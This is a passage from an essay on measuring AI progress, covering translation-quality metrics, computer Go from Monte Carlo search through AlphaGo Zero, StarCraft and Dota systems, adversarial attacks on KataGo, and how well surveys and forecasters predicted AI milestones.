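The two leading models in the first column come from the same developers as the judges. Favouritism can't fully explain their lead, because both also lead with OpenAI's judge, but DeepSeek's advantage over GPT-6.1-Sol shrinks from 3.1 points to 1.7 with that judge.

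Quality in less common languages has risen quickly. In translation between Chinese and 64 languages with little training data, Tencent's previous model scored 63.9 and its successor 91.5, after the company expanded coverage from 38 languages to 102. The gain was under four points for 33 better-supported languages, also paired with Chinese. However, for translation between Mandarin and languages such as Tibetan and Uyghur, one set of judges gave GPT-6.1-Sol 92 and the other gave it 72, so the judges may be unreliable there. Errors also remain common. In 5,000 samples of real-world text, the judges found at least one mistranslation in 32% of outputs from Tencent's new model, down from 56%.

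Human translations have become less useful as a standard. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an automatic judge that ranked machine translations corrected by people at the top and translations people wrote from scratch in the middle. This could be because revised work is better than a first draft, or because the judge penalises the freer wording of human translators. A flawed reference translation can also mislead older metrics. In *REBEAL* (2026), swapping names in the references caused a metric that counts matching character sequences to reverse the order of 8 of 36 pairs of systems.

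The metrics that replaced BLEU are now becoming outdated too. *Hy-MT3* reproduces WMT's 2026 figures for how closely automatic scores follow human ratings, averaged over single passages and whole systems. The best language-model judges reach about 0.83. The 2022 version of COMET gets 0.74, close to the character-matching metric (0.75) and a variant of BLEU (0.73). A likely reason, given in *North Small Translate*, is that once errors are rare, differences in score mostly reflect which words the metric scores higher.

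### Time spent correcting machine output

The time a professional needs to correct a machine's draft looks like a more durable measure, because it is measured in seconds and matters to people who pay for translation. Translated, an Italian translation company, published the best-known series in 2022, based on about 2 billion edits by 136,000 translators. The average time to check and correct a machine's suggestion fell from about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 to about 2 seconds in 2022. Marco Trombetti, the company's chief executive, estimated that checking a top translator's work takes about 1 second per word. He expected machines to reach that level, which he called "singularity", by the end of the decade.

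The forecast depends heavily on the shape of the curve:

| What continues after 2022 | When correction takes 1 second per word |
| --- | --- |
| The time falls by the same 0.21 seconds each year | about 2027 |
| The time falls by the same 7.7% each year | about 2031 |
| The time above 1 second halves every 5.3 years | never (1.35 seconds in 2030) |

All three curves pass through the company's starting and ending figures. The straight line reaches zero around 2031, which is impossible as long as someone still reads the text. The third curve approaches the floor without reaching it. Correction time also changes for reasons unrelated to translation quality. Better editing software or lower pay per word could make translators faster, while they could become slower if clients published easy texts unedited and left them with the harder ones. Even if correction time did fall to 1 second, that would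 show only that machine drafts need no more fixing than a colleague's, not that machines have general intelligence.

In an experiment reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) gave 300 professional translators help from one of thirteen language models, or no help. Each tenfold increase in a model's training compute cut the time per task by 12.3%. If that rate continued, halving the time would take roughly 190,000 times as much compute. Translators' grades also rose, so the time saved understates the benefit.

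Correction time and compute both suggest gradual improvement, as the BLEU scores did, but no single series runs from the phrase-based systems to the models of 2026. Progress on an old test appears to slow as scores approach the top, and scores then fall when a harder test replaces it, even though systems are still improving. WMT's best scores fell between 2024 and 2025 because the test was harder, so treating the two years as one series would wrongly suggest that machine translation had got worse.

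## What do Go and real-time strategy games show about progress?

Games are easier to score than translations because the rules determine the winner. They also don't saturate as fixed tests do, since two strong programs can always play each other. Go, a board game from China, drew particular interest because programs stayed weak at it long after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

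### Go programs before AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. Amateur ranks count down through the kyu grades to 1 kyu, then up through the dan grades. Professionals have their own dan scale. A gap of one amateur rank is worth about one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player starts with.

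The Elo system gives finer measurements. It assigns each player a rating such that

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

An Elo lead of 230 points means a 79% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 means 91%. Elo uses the same log-odds scale as the ImageNet results but in different units, so every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. Only differences between ratings are meaningful. The formula also assumes that one number per player is enough to predict the odds in every pairing.

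The methods that worked for chess failed at Go. A Go player has about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with about 35 and 80 in chess (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*). Chess programs look some moves ahead and then score the position, largely by counting pieces. Gelly and colleagues (2012) explain in *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* that counting doesn't work in Go because a player who is behind in territory often has a better strategic position. The best scoring formulas were about as accurate as a beginner's judgment.

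Progress in computer Go was slow and uneven. Until 2000, the winner of the Ing Cup, an annual computer tournament, played strong young humans for prizes, with a large handicap in its favour. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that programs gained a bit under one stone a year in these games. The handicap they needed fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but didn't fall during a separate three-year period. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, faster processors made little difference between about 2000 and 2006 because Go programs had no good way to use the extra power.

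Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, gave them one. The program keeps a tree of possible continuations and repeats a cycle:

1. It follows the most promising moves down the tree.
2. From the end of that path, it plays the game out with partly random moves.
3. It updates the win count of every move on the path.
4. It adds a new position to the tree.

A move that often leads to wins in these random games is probably good, so the program can judge a position without a scoring formula. The best programs on KGS, an online Go server, rose nine ranks, from 6 kyu to 4 dan, by 2012, which put the leader in the top 5% of ranked players there. In 2009 a program given a seven-stone handicap beat a top professional. Extra computing power now helped too, although Grace found that each doubling added only about 100 Elo points, and fewer as programs got stronger.

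### How AlphaGo chose its moves

AlphaGo, which Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced in January 2016, kept the tree search but used neural networks to guide it. The networks were convolutional, like AlexNet, and received the board as input in the form of a 19×19 image.

One of them, the policy network, proposes moves. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from the games of strong amateurs, until it could predict the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier network. DeepMind then improved a copy through self-play, in which the copy played against its own earlier versions. After each game, the training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely.

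The value network estimates who will win from a given position. When DeepMind trained it on human games, it memorised them, because successive positions in a game are almost identical and share the same result. DeepMind solved this by generating more than 30 million self-play games and taking one position from each.

At each point in the tree, the search follows the move with the highest value of

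average result so far + c × P × √(visits to all moves) ÷ (1 + visits to this move)

Here P is the probability that the policy network gives the move, and c is a constant. The second part is large at first for moves that the network favours, and shrinks as the search tries them. When the search reaches the end of its path, AlphaGo evaluates the position twice, once with the value network and once by playing the game out with a faster, cruder policy. It passes the average of the two results back up the path. When time runs out, it plays the move it has visited most.

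DeepMind removed parts of AlphaGo to test how much each contributed. The full program, running on one machine, rated 2,890. Its rating fell to 2,416 without the value network and to 2,177 without the playouts. The policy network alone, with no search, rated 1,517. Silver and colleagues described the networks without search as matching state-of-the-art tree search programs. That is fair for Pachi, a free program that rated 1,298, but not for Crazy Stone, the strongest rival in their tournament, which rated 1,929.

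In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none, though Fan won two of five informal games played with less thinking time. An improved version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one in March 2016. Another version, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals in January 2017, and in May AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player.

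### What AlphaGo Zero removed

AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017, learned without any human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) also removed the playouts and the hand-designed descriptions of the board, and merged the policy and value networks into one.

Training began with random play. For every move, the program ran a search of 1,600 simulations guided by its current network. The search usually found a better move than the network's first choice, so DeepMind trained the network to imitate the search and to predict the winner. The improved network made the next round of searches stronger. After 36 hours the program overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. A larger network, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11.

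DeepMind also trained the same type of network on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day. Some of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from image recognition research. In a comparison on fixed data, switching to a residual network, the design behind the 2015 ImageNet winner, added more than 600 Elo points. Merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more.

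| Program | Date | Hardware used to play | Elo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GnuGo (no Monte Carlo search) | – | 1 CPU | 431 |
| Pachi | – | 16 CPUs | 1,298 |
| Crazy Stone | 2015 | 32 CPUs | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo, single machine | October 2015 | 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo, distributed | October 2015 | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | 3,140 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
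| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | October 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

CPUs are general-purpose processors and TPUs are Google's AI chips. The figures come from two DeepMind tournaments with nearly the same rating scale, since the distributed AlphaGo was rated 3,140 in the first and 3,144 in the second. The formula predicts results between these programs well. AlphaGo Zero's 327-point lead over Master implies an 87% chance of winning, and it won 89% of their games. The top ratings are a weaker guide to results against people, because they are based almost entirely on games between programs.

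### Was AlphaGo ahead of the trend?

Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, argued just before the Lee Sedol match that AlphaGo was less of a leap than it seemed. Individuals, pairs or small university groups had built most earlier programs, while DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project and far more hardware. Other teams had already begun to improve their programs with neural networks, and an experimental version of Zen that used them briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016.

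DeepMind's own tests of AlphaGo on different hardware help to separate these causes. The version that played Fan Hui rated 1,211 points above Crazy Stone, and the gap divides as follows:

| Step | Elo gained |
| --- | --- |
| Crazy Stone to AlphaGo with 1 GPU | 252 |
| 1 GPU to 8 GPUs on one machine | 709 |
| One machine to the distributed version | 250 |

Brundage called the one-GPU version only slightly better than Crazy Stone, but its 252-point lead is about one amateur rank, or an 81% chance of winning. AlphaGo also had only two seconds a move in that test, while Crazy Stone had five in its own test. Still, nearly four-fifths of the gap appeared only when DeepMind added hardware.

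That doesn't mean hardware alone would have been enough. At 100 points per doubling, Crazy Stone would have needed more than 4,000 times its computing power to gain 1,211 points, and the true figure would be higher because each successive doubling adds less. The older programs also had no large neural networks to run on GPUs. Much of the benefit of DeepMind's method was that it could turn more computation into better play.

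AlphaGo was five to eight years ahead of the earlier pace of progress in computer Go, which was about one rank a year. The range comes from two ways of converting its lead over Crazy Stone into ranks. DeepMind equated one amateur rank with about 230 points, which makes the lead 5 ranks. The actual gap between GnuGo, at 5 kyu, and Crazy Stone, at 6 dan, works out at 150 points a rank, which makes the lead 8 ranks. According to AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, jumps worth more than about ten years of earlier progress are rare in any technology. AlexNet fell short of that threshold, and so does AlphaGo on these estimates. However, Brundage noted that progress had slowed in the years before 2015, and using a slower baseline could raise the upper estimate above ten years.

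The break from the trend is much clearer over the next two years. Between 2006 and 2015, the best programs gained roughly 1,500 points, or about 165 a year. From October 2015 to October 2017, AlphaGo gained about 2,000, or 1,000 a year. Better algorithms explain part of the acceleration, and so does training on a scale so unusual that some analysts treat the later AlphaGo systems as outliers in the compute trend. More hardware during play can't explain the acceleration, because the later versions ran on a single machine with four TPUs.

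AI also took far longer to cross the human range in Go than the roughly three years it took on ImageNet. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that programs needed more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level, which she dates to 2017. Brundage, however, was struck by how small the human range looked, since adding hardware to the same program was enough to take AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength. These observations are compatible, because crossing the range can take decades while researchers look for the right method, but only months once they have one that scales.

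### Why real-time strategy was harder

After Go, many researchers named real-time strategy as the next test. In StarCraft II, the best-known example, each player gathers resources, builds an economy and commands an army, all without pausing for the opponent to move. It is harder than Go in several ways:

- Players see only the areas near their own units, so they must scout and guess what the opponent is building.
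- A game involves thousands of actions, and an early economic decision may not pay off until much later.
- A player chooses what to do, with which units and where. DeepMind put the number of possible actions at about 10²⁶ per step.
- No single strategy beats all the others, so a program that has learned to beat one style of play may lose to another.

AlphaGo's search also depends on knowing the exact position and working out what each move would lead to. A program can't do this directly when most of the map is hidden. The two best-known systems, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, didn't use tree search. Instead, a neural network chose each action directly.

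### AlphaStar

In December 2018 DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professional StarCraft II players, TLO and MaNa, by five games to none each. The conditions favoured the program. Every game used the same map and the same race, out of StarCraft's three, and TLO usually played a different one. AlphaStar could also see everything visible on the map at once, while a person has to move the camera. Its average rate of actions was below the professionals', but in fights it could issue bursts of commands faster and more accurately than any person could. In January 2019 MaNa won a live game against a version that had to move a camera.

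Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) described a more restricted version in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. It played through a camera view, could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, and played all three races on the maps then used on the public ranking ladder. It began by imitating 971,000 recorded human games, which alone made it better than 84% of ranked players.

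DeepMind continued the training in a league, keeping past versions of the programs as opponents. A program that practises only against its current self can go in circles, learning to beat its latest strategy while forgetting how to beat older ones. DeepMind also added "exploiters", programs trained to find weaknesses in the main ones. An exploiter can help without being good at StarCraft in general, because a single attack that works forces the main program to learn how to stop it.

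The final AlphaStar played anonymously on the European ladder and reached Grandmaster, the top league, with each race, placing above 99.8% of ranked players. This result is better evidence of broad skill than the ten wins in 2018, because the opponents were varied and most did not know they were playing an AI. It doesn't show that AlphaStar could beat the best professionals, as AlphaGo had done in Go.

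### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 grew out of real-time strategy games, but each player controls one character, called a hero, on a team of five. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) counted about 20,000 decisions per game, each with 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions.

OpenAI Five learned by self-play, without human games. It played most of its training games against its current self and the rest against past versions. It received information about the game as numbers, not as screen images. OpenAI also simplified the game, most importantly by limiting both teams to 17 of the 117 heroes. Much of the difficulty of Dota lies in how heroes combine, so this removed a large part of what professionals have to know.

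OpenAI Five lost both its games against professional teams at Dota's main tournament in August 2018. In April 2019, after much more training, it beat the reigning world champions, OG, two games to none. OpenAI then let the public play against it for a few days, and it won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games. The two games against OG are a small sample, and the public games are a much larger one, but against weaker teams on average. Both the OG match and the public games used a reduced set of heroes, so neither result shows that OpenAI Five could win at full Dota.

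### Practice and narrowness

The programs needed enormous amounts of practice. AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol after about 2.5 million games of self-play, roughly halfway through a run of 4.9 million. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated that 2.5 million games would take nearly 300 years at an hour each. Someone who played ten games a day for 30 years would play about 110,000, and AlphaGo Zero needed about 23 times as many.

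Comparing AlphaGo Zero with a person is a little unfair, because people learn from teachers and centuries of recorded games, while AlphaGo Zero began with only the rules. But the original AlphaGo also needed many games, even though it started from human ones. It used 160,000 human games, 1.28 million games of self-play to improve its policy network and more than 30 million to train its value network. Carey suggested that it used about a tenth as many games as AlphaGo Zero, but he left out most of this self-play. Each self-play game took much less compute than one of AlphaGo Zero's, because the program did not search before each move.

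Programs played even more in the more complex games. DeepMind reported that each program in the 2018 AlphaStar league had up to 200 years of play. OpenAI Five had about 45,000 years by the time it beat OG. A person who played eight hours a day for ten years would have just over three. Such totals can fall. Hernandez and Brown estimated that later systems matched AlphaGo Zero and OpenAI Five with 8 and 5 times less compute, respectively. Even a large reduction would leave programs learning far less from each game than people do.

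All this practice produced skill at a single game, but the method was more general. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which applied one algorithm to chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go without specialist knowledge beyond the rules. DeepMind still trained a separate network for each game, so the one that played Go couldn't play chess. AI Impacts considered whether AlphaZero was a discontinuity in playing many games with one system, but it had not investigated the claim and questioned whether anyone had previously put much effort into that goal.

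General-purpose language models, by contrast, have some knowledge of many games but less skill at each. In August 2025 Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for AI competitions, held a chess tournament for eight of these models, which played without help from chess programs. OpenAI's o3 won the final 4–0, but another model was eliminated in the first round because it kept proposing illegal moves. Chess programs had already been beating world champions for decades. The tournament measured how far general training carries over to a game, which is a different kind of progress from AlphaGo's.

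### Beating a superhuman program with bad Go

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) showed that a player can beat a superhuman Go program without being extremely strong, which Elo ratings alone would not predict. The target was KataGo, a free program that learns by self-play in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero and is stronger than any human. The researchers trained an attacker solely to beat KataGo and let it consult KataGo's network to predict the program's replies.

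The attacker plays poorly by normal standards, and amateurs can beat it. It wins by luring KataGo into forming a ring of connected stones around some of the attacker's stones, then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The attacker won all 1,048 games against KataGo with no search, and 973 of 1,000 when KataGo used 4,096 visits, or steps of search, per move.

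A win rate of 97.3% would normally imply that the attacker was about 620 Elo points stronger than KataGo. Yet amateurs beat the attacker, and KataGo beats the amateurs. No set of Elo ratings can fit all three results, because Elo ratings place players on a single scale of strength. People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied it and won 14 of 15 games against a program built on KataGo, without computer help during play.

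KataGo's developer added examples of the attack to its training. This seemed to work at first. The original attacker won only 118 of 2,000 games when the updated network played without search, and none of 400 when the network searched with 600 visits. The researchers then trained the attacker further, and it beat the updated network with another version of the ring.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested three defences: training on hand-built examples of the attack, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of network. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood an attacker trained against the defended program. Against a 2024 version of KataGo trained on several kinds of attack, a new attacker won 56% of games even when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move. This is well below 97%, with KataGo using a much larger search, so the training probably helped.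 But a program that loses more than half its games to such an opponent still has a serious weakness at Go.

Despite these attacks, AlphaGo's victories still showed that a program could beat strong players who play normally. But they provide little evidence about the program's worst mistakes. Professionals had good reason to look for weaknesses, yet in years of play against such programs they did not find this one. Outside games, the difference between normal performance and worst mistakes matters whenever someone has a reason to look for those mistakes.

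### Tasks that resemble games

Progress in these games was fast partly because programs could easily play many practice games and get exact feedback. AlphaGo Zero had the exact rules of Go, so it could work out the result of any sequence of moves and score each finished game without a human. StarCraft and Dota are computer programs, so developers can run thousands of copies at once. Self-play also supplies an opponent of about the right strength at every stage.

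Formal mathematics comes close to meeting these conditions, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which adapted AlphaZero's approach to Lean, solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The search for faster algorithms can also come close. In 2022 DeepMind turned the search for faster ways to multiply matrices into a single-player game, and its AlphaZero-style program AlphaTensor found several that beat the best known. Ordinary programming partly meets the conditions, because a computer can run tests automatically but a faulty program may still pass them.

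In *AlphaGo Zero*, their announcement of the system, Silver and Hassabis (2017) hoped that similar techniques would help with protein folding, energy use and the search for new materials. DeepMind did succeed in protein folding, but with a different method. Its AlphaFold system learned mainly from structures that scientists had measured over decades, because no simulator was both fast and accurate enough to replace them. Robots can practise in simulation, but they must then cope with friction, wear and objects that the simulator modelled inaccurately. Translation has no exact score to practise against, as Tencent's entry in the 2025 contest showed.

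## How well were these milestones forecast?

Several people predicted when these milestones would be reached. Their errors give some idea of how far to trust similar predictions about later systems.

### Go before AlphaGo

David Levy, who spent most of his life working on game-playing programs, correctly predicted that no Go program would win a match against a professional by 1994. After that he told people programs would reach world-champion level in about 2035, as he recalls in HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play*. That was about 19 years too late if the milestone is AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol in 2016, or 18 if it is the win over Ke Jie in 2017.

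Others shared Levy's pessimism. In June 2012, at an event for winners of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, none of the 33 present raised a hand to predict that computers would beat people at Go within ten years. This is weak evidence, because the way the speaker asked the questions may have confused the audience, and because Ken Thompson, one of the winners, had just given his own very pessimistic view.

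People who extended a trend line did better. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the progress of Go programs and expected them to pass the best humans in four years, which was one year too early. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that programs were gaining about one amateur rank a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade if that continued. His forecast was seven or eight years too late because AlphaGo jumped ahead of that pace. Yamashita was also a little lucky. Progress slowed after 2011, so if he had updated his extrapolation in 2014, he would probably have chosen a later, less accurate date.

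### What researchers expected in 2016

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues ran the first large survey with dated predictions for many separate tasks, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied. The survey ran in May and June 2016, a few weeks after the Lee Sedol match. It covered 32 tasks, but each person saw only some of them, so the StarCraft date is based on 24 people's answers.

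Respondents gave three estimates for each task, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's estimates, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. The table gives that year for the five tasks closest to the milestones in translation and games.

| Task | Median date | How strict the wording was | Outcome by late 2026 |
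| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 2022 | Strict: at least half the games, given a video of the screen | AlphaStar reached Grandmaster in 2019 under different conditions |
| Beat the best Go players after equal practice | about 2034 | Strict: no more training games than a top player has had | AlphaGo Zero needed about 2.5 million games to overtake the version that beat Lee Sedol |
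| Translate about as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | Loose: "most types of text" and "most popular languages" | Reached by 2025, probably earlier |
| Translate speech in a new language | 2026 | Strict: learning that language only from subtitled films | Hard to judge, as developers normally use all the data they can get |
| Translate a newly discovered language | about 2033 | Strict: as well as a team of experts, from one bilingual document | Hard to judge without a language that is absent from the training data |

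The forecast for everyday translation was about right. The question listed Czech, Chinese and Arabic as examples of difficult languages, and in the 2025 WMT contest the best machines beat or nearly matched professional translators in language pairs that included each of them. The milestone only required machines to match an untrained bilingual person, which is a lower standard than a professional.

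The Go forecast depends almost entirely on the limit on practice. AlphaGo had arguably done the task without that limit two months before the survey, but the median respondent expected to wait nearly 18 years for an AI to do it within the limit. Grace and colleagues put Lee Sedol's lifetime total at about 50,000 games, so AlphaGo Zero exceeded the limit by a factor of about 50.

All these dates are less certain than they look, because the answers depended on how the researchers asked. Half the respondents gave a year for each probability, and the other half gave a probability for each of several years. The two groups should have agreed, but they differed on when an AI could compose a US Top 40 song. The typical person in the first group saw an even chance within 10 years, while the typical person in the second gave a 27.5% chance by then. Grace and colleagues averaged the two sets of answers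 because they had no good reason to prefer either.

### Did AlphaStar meet the StarCraft milestone?

On a loose reading, yes, and three years early, since AlphaStar reached Grandmaster in 2019 and the median forecast was 2022.

AlphaStar didn't meet the milestone as written. The milestone required a program to win at least half its games against the best human players, and neither AlphaStar's ladder games nor its 2018 matches showed that it could. The program also had to play from a video of the screen, but AlphaStar received the positions and properties of units as data, so it didn't have to recognise them in an image.

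But respondents estimated when the task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to, whether or not any did. Perhaps DeepMind could have adapted AlphaStar to video and trained it to beat the world's best players by 2022, but we can't check. So the forecast is three years too late, or too early, or impossible to score, depending on which part of the question we take most seriously.

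More precise forecasts can have the same problem. Brundage gave a 60% chance of progress in StarCraft through deep learning, which he defined as a deep-learning program finishing in the top three of an annual tournament. The best one came fourth, so he marked the forecast false, but he noted that it was true on another plausible reading, since deep learning had done well on parts of the game. He also gave a 50% chance that an AI system would beat a professional player by the end of 2018, and AlphaStar did so that December.

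### Scoring the whole list

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, judged in February 2023 whether AI had done each of the 32 tasks. He counted a task as done only if there was a public example, which avoids having to judge what was feasible but probably misses some successes. By his count AI had done 10, and the respondents' probabilities implied about 9.

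He also calculated a Brier score, the usual measure of accuracy for probabilities:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

Each forecast is scored by the squared difference between its probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25. The survey's respondents got 0.19. If they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, or two-thirds as long, they would have scored 0.26 or 0.27. When Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the tasks, the score rose to 0.31, so respondents had some idea of which tasks would come first.

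I don't put much weight on the 0.19. Within two days of publishing, Levermore changed his mind about StarCraft and one other task, and the score rose to 0.21. Giving every task a 31% chance, the share Levermore first counted as done, would also have scored 0.21. Nobody knew that share in 2016, but experts should be able to beat a forecast that treats every task the same.

Levermore found that AI had moved faster than respondents expected in writing and coding, but slower in games and robotics. The largest errors have since turned up in mathematics, where respondents were far too pessimistic. The 2016 median for matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a very hard contest for undergraduates, was about 2050. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that several AI systems got perfect scores at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The Olympiad is a different test, for school students,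 but the 2050 forecast now looks decades too late.

### How the dates moved

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 researchers took part in 2023, with about 250 estimates for each task. Between the two rounds, the median date moved earlier for 21 of the 32 original tasks and later for 11. Go and all three translation tasks moved earlier, while StarCraft moved later. Most of these changes were small enough to be due to chance.

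In the journal version of the same paper, however, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) found that forecasts for 15 of 18 tasks had moved later since the 2016 survey. That seems odd after six or seven years of fast progress, especially as a separate 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), had found forecasts for several milestones moving earlier.

The survey method probably explains part of this. AI Impacts kept every old task on the list, even those AI could already do, and the fitted curves start at the date of the survey, so the median can never fall in the past. The 2016 forecast for StarCraft was 2022, so respondents in the summer of 2022 could hardly avoid giving a later date. A later date may also mean that researchers had read the conditions closely and decided that AlphaStar didn't meet them.

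One task added in the 2023 survey was solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without further human input. The median respondent expected this to take 27 years, but it took less than three. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*. The condition of no further human input may not have been met, because the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

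AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods listed the results as still to come.

### Forecasting benchmark scores

A benchmark score is much easier to judge than a milestone. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, commissioned forecasts through the platform Hypermind, with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. Forecasters predicted the best scores over the next four years on four benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), a video-recognition test, and a test of recognising images deliberately altered to cause errors.

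Progress beat the forecasts on the first three benchmarks and fell short on the altered images. The largest miss was on MATH. When the best score was about 7%, forecasters expected 52% by 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly bold, but a Google model scored 50.3% in 2022. The results for both MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. Hypermind's software may have contributed to these misses. One forecaster complained in the comments on *AI forecasting one year in* that the software limited how wide an interval could be, though he thought his MATH forecast would very likely have missed anyway. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt compared several groups' forecasts for June 2023 and found that AI experts had done well, although a year earlier he had thought they were even more pessimistic than the other forecasters.

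Forecasters did better in 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, collected predictions from 421 people between November 2024 and January 2025. The survey had no prize pool like Hypermind's, but it did have a leaderboard. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results:

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
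| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was almost exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. People who gave 80% intervals were well calibrated, since on average about 81% of the intervals for these benchmarks contained the result.

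These respondents weren't typical AI researchers. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The timing also helped them somewhat. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to about 24%. The median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards.

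### Trend lines against experts

Grace and colleagues mention a long-term study of political forecasting in which experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. The record for AI is more mixed. Extrapolating trends clearly predicted progress in Go better than expert opinion did. Epoch AI also thinks forecasters underestimated scores on Cybench, a test of hacking, partly because some ignored the trend and reasoned from how hard the tasks seemed. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on the test.

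Revenue forecasts, by contrast, were too low. The median respondent in the 2025 survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by December, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Many respondents had started from an outdated figure and assumed revenue would double or triple each year. That growth rate was also too low. Revenue grew 4.8-fold, and tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

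Sometimes experts and a trend line are wrong together. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The research group METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled human needs to complete it, and the best model at the time managed 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. The experts' figure implies a doubling about every seven months. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model.

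METR has since estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, in a November 2026 report on the abilities that matter for AI research and development. That estimate is for tasks that models complete half the time. If the same pace holds at 80% success, 1.5 hours in April would become about 7.5 hours by the end of December. In April, a forecaster could have extrapolated from either the slower long-run pace or a faster recent one, and the two forecasts would have differed by a factor of two.

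## Can results on different tests be joined into one trend?

Recognising photographs, translating news, playing Go and playing StarCraft II are very different tasks, yet AI made famous advances in all four between 2012 and 2019. Many people saw these as signs of a single underlying advance. The dates alone could be a coincidence, but methods also spread from field to field. DeepMind's Go programs used network designs from image recognition, and most language models use the Transformer, which was first tested on translation. The same few ideas would probably not have recurred if these fields had advanced for separate reasons.

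Shared methods are good evidence of a common cause, but they don't show how fast AI as a whole was improving, because that requires a measure that applies across fields and years.

### Choosing milestones after the fact

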